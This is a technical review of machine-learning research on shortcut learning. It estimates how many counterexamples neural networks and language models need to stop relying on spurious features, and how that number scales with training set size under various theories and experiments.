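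For each amount of pretraining there was a fairly sharp change, over a narrow range of counterexamples, from mostly following the surface feature to mostly following the linguistic one. With about 10,000 training examples, the percentages translate into these numbers:

| Words of pretraining | Where the change happened | Number of counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | Not complete at 1% | More than 100 |
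| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% | None on some tasks |

These figures are averages over 20 tasks, and they mark where the linguistic feature starts to win, which is a looser standard than near-zero error. Individual tasks could need more counterexamples. When the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title-case capitalisation, the model trained on 1 billion words generalised robustly only with 1% counterexamples, or 100. The published RoBERTa model needed 0.1%, or 10. Because of the gaps between the percentages tried, the true reduction for this task could be anywhere from threefold to a hundredfold.

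The surface features also differed greatly from one another. Most models ignored sentence length even when it fitted the labels perfectly. They relied heavily on capitalisation, and less on word order and on whether the sentence contained "the". Even with no counterexamples, the published model usually used the linguistic feature rather than "the". So the number of counterexamples needed to stop a model from adopting one shortcut may be a very poor guide to the number needed for another, even on the same 10,000 sentences.

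More pretraining text may not be the only cause of the improvement. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets to prevent overfitting, so network size varied too. Unlike the others, the published model was trained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. But the trend holds across the whole range of pretraining sizes and 3,471 training runs, so I would be surprised if more text didn't contribute.

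Warstadt and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues explain the effect of pretraining somewhat differently. Warstadt and colleagues found that models with little pretraining could often detect a linguistic feature that they didn't use, and they excluded runs in which a model couldn't detect one of the two features. They conclude that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, and to a lesser extent how to represent them. On Lovering and colleagues' account, a model that can detect a feature may still need many examples to extract it. More pretraining could reduce that number long after accuracy has reached its ceiling, and the model would then look as if it had acquired a preference. Final accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring minimum description length (MDL) at each level of pretraining could. If the MDL ratio stopped changing while the number of counterexamples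 needed kept falling, Warstadt and colleagues would be right that something other than extractability is involved.

### Making the shortcut easier to extract

The evidence so far comes from features that happened to be easy or hard to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied this difficulty directly and observed the effect on the model. They call how easy a feature is to extract its availability, and distinguish it from predictivity, the probability that the feature on its own gives the right label. If the intended feature is always right, a shortcut with k counterexamples among N training examples has a predictivity of 1 − k/N. Adding counterexamples lowers the shortcut's predictivity, so the question is how far it must fall to offset the shortcut's greater availability.

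Their training examples start out as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. The sign of the intended feature's number indicates the correct label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut's number does so between 50% and 90% of the time. They turn each number into a vector with 100 components, pointing in a random direction, and add the two vectors to get the network's input. To make the shortcut more available, they multiply its vector by a constant, for example 64. This makes the vector larger without changing the information it carries about the label.

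Since the intended feature is wrong 10% of the time in this setup, even a perfect classifier should make some use of the shortcut. One can work out how much. With reliabilities of 90% and 85%, and the correlation of 0.6 between the two numbers that they used, the best rule gives the intended feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. If the shortcut's reliability drops to 78%, the best rule ignores it. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as

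bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

where reliance is how much more closely the decisions follow the shortcut than the intended feature. A bias of 0 means that the model uses the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and in one example the bias was 0.53. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLU (which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). Linear networks had little bias.

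Linear networks should do better because, if the shortcut is 64 times as loud, a linear model can give it a weight 64 times as small and make the same decisions. Hermann and colleagues prove, using some approximations, that availability biases wide two-layer networks with ReLU units but not their linear counterparts. Linear models can still learn spurious correlations, though. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that the amount a linear regression learns depends on the covariance of the data and on the strength of ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty plausibly favours a loud shortcut, because a quiet feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

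Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They drew a circle and a square in each image. The shortcut determined the circle's colour, and the intended feature determined the square's. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the model was biased towards it even if it was less predictive than the square. This might partly explain why image classifiers so often use the background, which tends to take up more of an image than the object does.

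These experiments supply some of the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked, since only the availability of the shortcut changed and the networks' behaviour changed with it. But they don't show how many counterexamples are enough to stop a network from adopting a shortcut, because the intended feature was sometimes wrong too. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples. At a reliability of 85%, the shortcut was wrong on about 480 of them and the intended feature on about 320, so the intended feature was right on only about 160 more examples than the shortcut. A network that kept using the shortcut under those conditions might well give it up if the intended feature were right on all 480 counterexamples.

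They also kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results don't favour the share rule over the count rule. The share rule can seem natural when the problem is described as a trade-off between predictivity and availability, because predictivity is by definition a proportion. *Complexity Matters* also kept the size fixed, and its results don't favour the share rule either. Its synthetic task separately controls the shortcut's complexity relative to the intended feature and the shortcut's correlation with the label. This would suit an experiment on training set size well, if the number of counterexamples were held constant while the correlation rose with N.

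### Counterexamples in newer language models

Most of the models above are small and old, but some recent work on larger language models studies related questions. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) trains Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion parameters on two artificial shortcuts in a sentiment task and a natural one in MNLI. The aim is to diagnose reliance on a shortcut from the model's internal representations, and to reduce it. This is similar to using MDL, but it is a different question from how many counterexamples the model needs.

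*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of a spurious correlation in models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. The models first learn facts about invented individuals, then train on examples in which the right answer to a question about an unknown individual is "I don't know". With stronger correlations, the models recalled fewer facts about known individuals and were less likely to say "I don't know" about unknown ones. This held across the range of model sizes. The refusal examples resemble counterexamples because they penalise the model for guessing from a superficial cue, but the experiment doesn't test how many of them would overcome it.

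*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training sets in which 10% or 90% of the data contain a spurious feature. In one of its examples, the model learns from pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and 90% of the correct answers mention a random year such as 1947, while the incorrect ones never do. In the remaining 10% of pairs, neither answer mentions a year, so a model that always prefers answers with years gets the 90% right but needs another way to choose in the rest. These remaining pairs aren't counterexamples, because in a counterexample only the incorrect answer would mention a year. Going from 90% to 10% therefore reduces the evidence for the shortcut without adding any evidence against it, and it could have quite a different effect from adding counterexamples.

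## What does theory predict when the training set grows?

Extractability helps explain c in the formula budget = c × Nᵃ, but explains little about a. Theories of learning predict very different values for a: slightly below 0, exactly 1, or somewhere in between. Much of the difference comes from whether a learner adds up the evidence from its counterexamples or averages it over the whole training set. When the training set grows from ten thousand examples to a million, the same 100 counterexamples keep their full weight if the learner adds, but only a hundredth of it if the learner averages.

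### The shortest description

Minimum description length gives a simple account of when a learner should drop a shortcut. Suppose a sender transmits the labels by stating a rule and then listing the examples on which it fails. The shortcut gives a short rule with some exceptions, while the intended feature gives a longer rule with none. A learner that picks the shortest total description keeps the shortcut until listing the exceptions takes more bits than the longer rule would add.

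If m training examples contain the shortcut and k of them are counterexamples, there are C(m, k) possible lists, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Picking out the right list takes log₂ C(m, k) bits. As an illustration, suppose the intended rule is 200 bits longer than the shortcut:

| Examples with the shortcut (m) | Counterexamples at which the learner switches (k) | Bits per exception |
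| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 13.9 |
| 10 million | 10 | 21.1 |

The budget falls as the training set grows, because identifying one exception among ten million examples takes more bits than identifying one among a thousand. In the formula, a is about −0.16 between the first two rows and −0.09 between the last two, so it moves towards 0.

A learner could also treat the exceptions as mislabelled examples and not list them at all. Suppose it assumes that a fraction e of all labels are wrong, and that this is true. Agreeing examples then give no evidence either way, because both rules predict the same label. On a counterexample, the label fits the intended rule with probability 1 − e, which is worth log₂((1 − e)/e) bits in its favour, and fits the shortcut with probability e, which is worth the same number of bits against it. On average, each counterexample is worth

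(1 − 2e) × log₂((1 − e)/e) bits.

At 1% noise, each counterexample contributes 6.5 bits, so it takes about 31 to cover a gap of 200 bits. At 10% noise, each contributes 2.5 bits, and it takes about 79. Neither number depends on m, so a is 0. If the learner has to estimate the noise rate from the data, it needs about 40 counterexamples at 1% noise when m is 1,000, but about 31 when m is 100,000. In the April 2020 experiments, noise also raised the number of counterexamples needed, with a slight increase when some training labels were flipped.

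Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop a theory of this kind for neural networks. In their version, the learner minimises

length of the model + N × average number of extra bits per label,

where the extra bits are those that the model wastes because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. The length of the model is a fixed cost, while the wasted bits pile up with N. A short but unreliable model therefore wins on small training sets and loses on large ones.

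They vary N while keeping the mixture of examples the same. Under the share rule, this growth would never remove a shortcut, but under their formula it eventually does. Suppose that every example contains the shortcut, that the intended feature is always right, and that the gap is again 200 bits. If 10% of the examples are counterexamples, the learner switches to the intended feature at about 430 examples, 43 of them counterexamples. At 1%, it switches at about 2,500 examples, with 25 counterexamples, and at 0.1%, it switches at about 17,500, with 18. When counterexamples are rarer, the learner needs a larger training set to switch, but fewer counterexamples.

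To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with the colour of the digit as a shortcut. They estimated the length of each model from how much data a network needed to learn the feature in isolation, which is close to how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. They used these estimates to predict the training-set size at which a network should switch from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another. Across all their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. Networks also switched with less training data when the colour was less reliable, as the theory predicts.

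This is decent evidence against a strict share rule in that task, since the networks switched from colour to shape while the proportions stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for a = 0. The larger samples also contained more digits to learn shapes from, which could have caused the switch by itself. The switch also shows only that shape came to matter more than colour, not that error on counterexamples was low. Finally, the theory compares only models that use entirely separate features, whereas the real networks used both colour and shape partway through the switch.

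A training set large enough to rule out a simple shortcut can also be large enough for a network to learn a more complicated one. In a second set of experiments, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label very well, but the watermarks came from a bank of arbitrary patterns that the network had to memorise. The networks relied on the shape of the digit when trained on medium-sized sets and switched to the watermarks on larger ones.

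One weakness of the description-length account is that it isn't obvious how many bits a neural network takes to describe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a code for the weights has to round them to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the length of the model and its fit to the data. Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the length from learning speed, but their estimate depends on the training procedure.

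The account also seems to be wrong about hard features. In the number-sequence task of Lovering and colleagues, the gap between "prefix duplicate" and its shortcut was about 176,000 bits. A list of exceptions never takes more than one bit per example, so with 100,000 examples that contain the shortcut, no number of counterexamples would justify switching to the intended feature. With 10 million such examples, about 16,000 counterexamples would be enough. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a larger training set should help most when the intended feature is hard. But in the very similar experiments of April 2020, the harder features showed more signs of dilution.

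### Adding up losses or averaging them

Most training procedures minimise a loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the examples), often with a penalty on large weights. When there is a penalty, the value of a can depend on whether the loss is a sum or an average over the N examples. Without one, the choice makes no difference, because dividing the whole loss by N leaves the best model unchanged.

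Here is another illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the learner has to choose between the shortcut and the intended feature, and minimises

(sum of losses) / N + λ × penalty.

The shortcut loses 2 units more than the intended feature on every counterexample, and the two do equally well on everything else. The intended feature needs larger weights, and its penalty is higher by 100. With λ = 0.0001, the learner switches when 2k/N exceeds 0.01, so counterexamples must make up 0.5% of the training set. If the learner minimises the sum of the losses plus the same penalty with λ = 1, it switches when 2k exceeds 100, whatever N is:

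| How the learner weighs loss and penalty | k at N = 10,000 | k at N = 1,000,000 | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, fixed λ | 50 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Average loss, λ shrinks as 1/√N | 50 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Average loss, λ shrinks as 1/N | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Summed loss, fixed λ | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same rule in different units. They also match the description-length learner, which adds up bits over examples but counts the bits for the learned rule only once. A Bayesian with a fixed prior does the same with log-probabilities. So one would expect a learner that treats a larger training set as more evidence to follow the count rule.

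Training software usually averages the loss over a batch and leaves the strength of the penalty (weight decay) at whatever value the experimenter chose. In theory, this setup matches the first row, which predicts the share rule. I doubt that this is enough to establish which rule holds in practice, because a model fine-tuned for three epochs may stop long before weight decay has had much effect. The illustration also assumes that a model that uses the shortcut keeps getting the training counterexamples wrong, but a large network can memorise them.

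Some evidence conflicts with the simple picture. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares settings for learning rate and weight decay on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Across these settings, accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the network handled worst varied by more than 20 percentage points. Of the two runs shown in detail, the better one had the larger learning rate and weight decay, whereas in the illustration a larger penalty protects the shortcut. Because both settings changed together, weight decay may not have caused the improvement, but a theory of the budget still has to take into account how networks train.

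### Gradient descent and hard-to-fit examples

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why gradient descent picks up a shortcut even when the intended feature is simple and always right. They study linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results, and predict the label from the sign of the total. The margin of an example is this total multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the prediction is correct.

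If the training data can be separated perfectly, gradient descent on the usual losses eventually approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

In the simplest case, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, shape and background. Shape is +1 or −1 and always matches the label, while background usually matches the label. If each class has at least a few counterexamples, the max-margin classifier gives the background a weight of exactly zero, however rare the counterexamples are. Real networks don't behave like this, so something must be missing from the example.

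Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the missing factor is variation in difficulty among real examples. They turned handwritten digits into 50,000 random features and fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of different sizes. The classifiers needed larger norms to fit larger training sets. Since counterexamples are few, fitting only them takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole set. The smallest-norm solution therefore relies on the shortcut for most of the agreeing examples and uses the intended feature just enough to get the counterexamples right. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

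Let r be the norm needed to fit the counterexamples divided by the norm needed to fit the whole training set, in both cases without the shortcut. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r is near 1, the upper bound forces w towards 0. When r is near 0, the lower bound pushes w towards 1. Reversing the shortcut in the second case changes an example's margin from 1 to about −1.

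Now hold k fixed and add agreeing examples. The norm for the counterexamples stays roughly the same and the norm for the whole set can only rise, so r falls and the classifier leans more on the shortcut. How quickly this happens depends on how the norm grows with the number of examples, and one can work out a for a few cases:

- If the norm grows as a power of the number of examples, r depends only on k/N, and a is 1. For example, if it grows as the square root, 100 counterexamples give r = 0.1 at N = 10,000 and r = 0.01 at N = 1,000,000. The guaranteed weight on the shortcut rises from 0.37 to 0.80.
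- If the norm grows as the logarithm, keeping r constant requires k = Nʳ, so a equals r. With r at 0.5, the budget would be 100 at N = 10,000 and 1,000 at N = 1,000,000.
- If the norm levels off, adding agreeing examples eventually stops mattering, and a is 0.

Nagarajan and colleagues don't say which case is typical. They take the growth of the norm as given and suspect the cause is that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. For neural networks, they used how far the weights move during training as a rough substitute for the norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this distance kept growing with the training set when the learning rate was fixed. It levelled off when the learning rate decayed, though they consider that an unfair way to compare training sets of different sizes.

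They also say that they didn't try to make the bounds numerically tight, so the formula isn't suitable for calculating how many counterexamples are needed. Puli and colleagues give an example in which a model has a positive weight on the shortcut and still reaches 100% test accuracy, so a positive weight doesn't always cause errors.

If the geometric account is right, though, the harm from adding agreeing examples depends on which ones are added. A million near-copies of easy examples should do little harm, because the classifier already fits them by a wide margin, but a million varied examples could do a lot. This might be why results from artificial tasks, where the agreeing examples are all much alike, look closer to the count rule than results from natural data would.

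### Gradient descent that stops early

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier extremely slowly and reaches it only in the limit of infinite training. The model can therefore rely on a shortcut for a long time, even if the max-margin classifier would ignore it. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew.

At the start of training, every example pulls on the weights about equally hard. If the shortcut is right on a share p of the examples, it gets a push proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Later, the model fits most examples well and the pulls become tiny, so it takes a very long time to undo that early push. For data without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues show that after training time t, the contribution of the shortcut divided by the contribution of the intended feature is at most of the order of

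ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t.

With 100 counterexamples, the numerator rises from 4.6 at N = 10,000 to 9.2 at N = 1,000,000. This looks like dilution, but it is only an upper bound. Their lower bound,

ln((1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))) / ln t,

hardly moves, because its numerator goes from 0.59 to 0.68. The general theorem therefore leaves a open.

For the example with two clean features, they solve the equations exactly, and the solution does give a value for a. They use the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the margin, and take gradient steps so small that training becomes continuous. When both features take the values +1 and −1, the margins at time t are

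agreeing examples: ln(1 + 2pt)

counterexamples: ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Since 1 − p is k/N, the margin on counterexamples is ln(1 + 2kt/N). It depends on the number of counterexamples k, the training time t and the training set size N only through kt/N. For the same model and data, the stopping rule therefore determines whether the share rule or the count rule applies. If training runs for a fixed number of updates, t is constant, so k must grow in proportion to N to keep the margin the same (the share rule). If it runs for a fixed number of epochs, t grows in proportion to N, so the margin depends only on k (the count rule).

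The next table shows this calculation for 100 counterexamples. Reliance here means the shortcut's weight divided by the intended feature's weight.

| N | Training time t | Margin on agreeing examples | Margin on counterexamples | Reliance on the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (same updates) | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (same epochs) | 12.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

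The margin on counterexamples is positive in every row and would be with a single counterexample, so one is enough in this idealised case by the strict definition of the budget. But at a reliance of 0.95, the model starts making mistakes as soon as the shortcut is about 5% stronger than in training or the intended feature is slightly weaker. At a reliance of 0.43, the shortcut would have to be 2.3 times as strong as in training.

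Reliance still rises from 0.43 to 0.60 when the number of epochs is held fixed, because the longer training also increases the margin on the agreeing examples. Keeping reliance at 0.43 with a million examples would require about 660 counterexamples instead of 100, which makes a about 0.4. So a depends on both what is measured and when training stops.

Jha and colleagues didn't fix the number of updates, so this solution roughly predicts the flat curves they found for the easier features. They would probably have found much more dilution if they had trained for the same number of updates at every training set size.

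Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated the statistical skew in real networks. They built a balanced data set from two versions of the same images, one where the shortcut matched the label and one where it didn't. Then they copied the matching examples until they outnumbered the counterexamples by 10 to 1. Copies are no harder to fit than the originals, so they create no geometric skew. A fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more sensitive to changes in the shortcut. For CIFAR-10, the training set grew from 50,000 to 455,000 examples but contained only 5,000 distinct images.

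The number of counterexamples stayed the same there and the agreeing examples added no new information, so the result shows that a change in proportions alone can cause dilution. The result doesn't give a value for a, because it covers only two proportions and includes no search for the number of counterexamples that would have restored the original behaviour.

### Memorising the counterexamples

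A classifier can also get its counterexamples right without using the intended feature. Puli and colleagues show how this happens in a linear task with three kinds of input: a shortcut scaled by a factor B, an intended feature that always equals the label, and many random values unrelated to the label. They trained on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and 300 inputs per example, and the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

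The classifier could have scored perfectly using the intended feature alone. It got every training example right, but fewer than 40% right on a test set where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Even after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was about a billionth, test accuracy was still below 50%.

The classifier used the shortcut for the agreeing examples and the random values for the rest. Each counterexample has its own random pattern, so the classifier can recognise it individually, much as a student might memorise the answers to a few awkward exam questions. A pattern that fits one counterexample has little effect on other examples when there are many random inputs. The combination needs smaller weights than the intended feature does, because the shortcut is loud. On new counterexamples the memorised patterns are useless, and accuracy was about 30%. (Sagawa and colleagues had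 studied this kind of memorising in 2020, in models with more parameters than training examples.)

Puli and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. For a training set of size N with d inputs, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if

- k is less than N/10,
- d is at least C₁ × k × ln(3N), and
- B is greater than C₂ × √(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants, N is large enough, and the result holds with high probability. The second condition is the informative one for a. It says that the shortcut wins as long as k is below about d / (C₁ ln(3N)). If d stays the same while N goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, that threshold falls by about 31%. In this range the theorem gives no hint that a larger training set needs more counterexamples.

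The theorem gives only a lower limit on the budget. The classifier certainly fails below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens above it, so the true budget might still grow with N. If the number of inputs, d, is instead a fixed fraction of N, the threshold is proportional to N / ln(3N), and a is just under 1. People who collect more data also often train a larger model on it. If the extra parameters make counterexamples easier to memorise, the budget could rise with N even if the extra data would not have raised it for the smaller model.

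The theorem also suggests that, with long enough training, 100 copies of one counterexample should have no more effect than the original. Copying a counterexample gives it more weight, and Puli and colleagues note that giving some examples more weight leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. With short training, copies would still help, because they reduce the statistical skew.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins and suggest training the model to give every example the same margin. The intended feature can do this because it predicts every example equally well, while the shortcut raises the margin on examples that agree with it and lowers the margin on counterexamples. They prove that with more training examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the intended feature. The proof requires only one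 counterexample, however far the training set grows beyond that size.

Real networks only approximate this. Puli and colleagues tried four loss functions that discourage large margins. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. These are averages over two runs, but they suggest that changing the loss function can partly substitute for extra counterexamples.

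### When no simple rule fits every example

Large margins can't be the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find shortcut learning in linear networks trained on the squared error, which doesn't reward ever larger margins. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. It splits what the network learns into separate directions, and each direction's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

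In their model, the examples form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters with the shortcut. Directions that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other and at a distance of 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

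share / (variance + share),

where share is the cluster's share of the training set and variance is how widely the examples scatter around their centres, averaged over the clusters. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 40% of the examples gets a weight of 0.80, and a cluster of counterexamples with 1% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.0001, they get 1.00 and 0.99, so the share hardly matters.

N doesn't appear in this formula. The direction of the counterexamples reaches half of its maximum weight when their share of the training set equals the variance. If the variance is 0.01, that takes 100 counterexamples among 10,000 examples and 10,000 among a million. This is the share rule, with c set by the variance.

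The result comes partly from how Lim and colleagues set up the problem. They replace the training set with a smooth distribution, as if N were infinite, and a distribution has proportions but no counts. This approximation is reasonable when there are far more examples than the model could memorise, but poor when a large network has only a few dozen counterexamples to memorise.

Still, the formula suggests that the share rule should be most accurate when the model is too simple, or the features too noisy, for a perfect fit. When the examples in a cluster scatter, no linear function produces exactly the right output for all of them. Training minimizes the average error, so it leaves errors on the rare examples, which add least to that average. When the scatter is tiny, the model can fit all the examples and doesn't have to trade errors on some for accuracy on others.

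This may also explain why Lim and colleagues disagree with Puli and colleagues about equal margins. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong penalty on large outputs gives a linear network the same decision boundary as the squared error does, and that boundary is still biased towards the shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' task, the intended feature has no scatter, so equal margins are possible and rule out the shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, equal margins are impossible, and the penalty can only balance one set of errors against another.

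Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in two dimensions, and its decision boundary moved with the sizes of the clusters only when the variance was large. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, they also found that the shortcut labels were better aligned with the fast-learning directions than the correct labels were. They did not vary the training set size at fixed k in either experiment.

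### Assumptions and predicted exponents

A prediction about a is only as reliable as its assumptions, and several of these depend on choices that experimenters make without thinking about shortcuts, such as when to stop training. Most of the values below for gradient descent follow from the published formulas with k held fixed, but the papers don't state them.

| Assumptions | Predicted a | Basis |
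| --- | --- | --- |
| The learner picks the shortest description and lists its exceptions | Slightly below 0, approaching 0 | Illustration, in line with Marty and colleagues |
| The learner treats exceptions as label noise at a known rate | 0 | Illustration |
| Average loss with a fixed penalty | 1 | Illustration |
| Summed loss, or a penalty that shrinks as 1/N | 0 | Illustration |
| Max-margin classifier; norm grows as a power of the number of examples | 1 | Nagarajan and colleagues, with assumed growth |
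| Max-margin classifier; norm grows as the logarithm | Between 0 and 1 | Nagarajan and colleagues, with assumed growth |
| Max-margin classifier; norm levels off, or new examples are copies | 0 | Nagarajan and colleagues, with assumed growth |
| Two clean features, fixed number of updates | 1 for a given margin on counterexamples | Exact solution by Nagarajan and colleagues |
| Two clean features, fixed number of epochs | 0 for a given margin on counterexamples; about 0.4 for a reliance of 0.43 | Exact solution by Nagarajan and colleagues |
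| The model can memorise counterexamples; number of inputs fixed | About 0, for a lower limit on the budget | Puli and colleagues |
| The model can memorise counterexamples; number of inputs grows with N | Just under 1, for a lower limit on the budget | Puli and colleagues |
| Exactly equal margins, more examples than inputs | 0 (one counterexample is enough) | Puli and colleagues |
| Linear network, squared error, scattered clusters, very large N | 1 | Lim and colleagues |

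## How many counterexamples did language models need on real datasets?

On real English datasets, a few hundred added counterexamples corrected BERT on one sentence pattern, but it still made errors on a harder pattern after about 8,000. None of these experiments varies N with k fixed, and the two main training sets are almost the same size, so the results give information about c in budget = c × Nᵃ but not about a.

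The two datasets are MNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP). QQP has about 364,000 pairs of questions, labeled for whether they mean the same thing. The shortcut in QQP is to treat questions made of the same words as paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) produced counterexamples by swapping words in real questions, which gave pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Human raters checked the labels.

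Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took trained models and trained them further on a small sample from a challenge set, a test set designed to make models fail. In their negation set, for example, every hypothesis ends in "and false is not true", because models trained on MNLI tend to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. One of their models was ESIM, a network for sentence pairs that is older than BERT and has no comparable pretraining.

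| Experiment | Training set | Examples added | Counterexamples as a share of N | Accuracy on targeted examples | Accuracy on other examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCoy and colleagues, BERT | MNLI (392,702) | 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, half of them counterexamples | 3.8% | Non-implied overlap: 16% → 100% | Comparatives: 28% → 73% (short), 26% → 33% (long) |
| Min and colleagues, BERT | MNLI | 101 subject/object swaps | 0.03% | Swaps: 19% → 53% | Other non-implied overlap: 30% → 44% |
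| Min and colleagues, BERT | MNLI | 405 swaps | 0.10% | Swaps: 19% → 100% | Other non-implied overlap: 30% → 64% |
| Min and colleagues, BERT | MNLI | 1,215 swaps | 0.31% | Swaps: 19% → 100% | Other non-implied overlap: 30% → 66% |
| Zhang and colleagues, BERT | QQP (364,000) | 11,988 pairs, about 8,200 of them counterexamples | 2.3% | PAWS: 33% → 85% | Ordinary QQP pairs: no loss |
| Liu and colleagues, ESIM, tuned afterwards | MNLI | 100 negation pairs | Under 0.03% | Over 90% of the gap closed | MNLI: still high |
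| Liu and colleagues, ESIM, tuned afterwards | MNLI | 100 pairs about numbers | Under 0.03% | Whole gap closed | MNLI: large fall |

The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the challenge set. Shares are fractions of the original training set. Min and colleagues report that MNLI has 297,000 examples, which would make their shares about a third higher.

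The 15,000 counterexamples in the first row are only an upper bound on the number required, which McCoy and colleagues list as an open question. The swaps give a tighter range, but only for one pattern. Going from 405 to 1,215 swaps raised accuracy on the other overlap pairs by two points, so fixing the remaining errors probably requires a different kind of counterexample. The 101 swaps that got BERT to 53% are well above the early estimate of 20 counterexamples per template. If those 20 came from the same templates as the test, they would have been easier to learn from than edited MNLI sentences.

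Small differences in how the pairs are built matter too. The swaps in the table pair an MNLI hypothesis with its own swapped version. When Min and colleagues instead paired the swapped hypothesis with the original MNLI premise, 1,215 pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-implied overlap pairs to only 44%, compared with 73% for the table's version. With 101 such pairs, accuracy fell from 28% to 7%. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels gave no reliable improvement. Human editing doesn't guarantee better data either, as *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports.

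### Adding examples during training and tuning on them afterwards

The 100 examples used by Liu and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 405 swaps used by Min and colleagues, because the two procedures present counterexamples to the model differently. The 405 swaps were mixed with ordinary examples in the MNLI training set. With batches of 32, the model sees a swap about once every 30 updates, and it would see the same 405 swaps less often in a larger training set.

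When tuning comes after training, every batch consists of challenge examples, however large the original training set was. N can then matter only through the model's starting weights. A model with more training might rely on the shortcut more firmly and need more updates to change, but those could come from repeating the same 100 examples. So the number of counterexamples needed for tuning should roughly follow the count rule, almost by construction. This doesn't show that the count rule holds when the counterexamples are in the training set from the start.

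For tuning, the composition of the small set matters more than N. Liu and colleagues point out that if nearly all of its examples have the same label, the model learns to give that label. A tuning set of only non-implied overlap pairs would teach the model to answer "no", so the set also needs implied pairs, which means that a set of 100 examples contains fewer than 100 counterexamples.

Tuning is also much faster than retraining. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, a 2019 paper on teaching models new types of inference, reports that tuning often takes only a few minutes, whereas retraining would mean going through more than 900,000 examples again.

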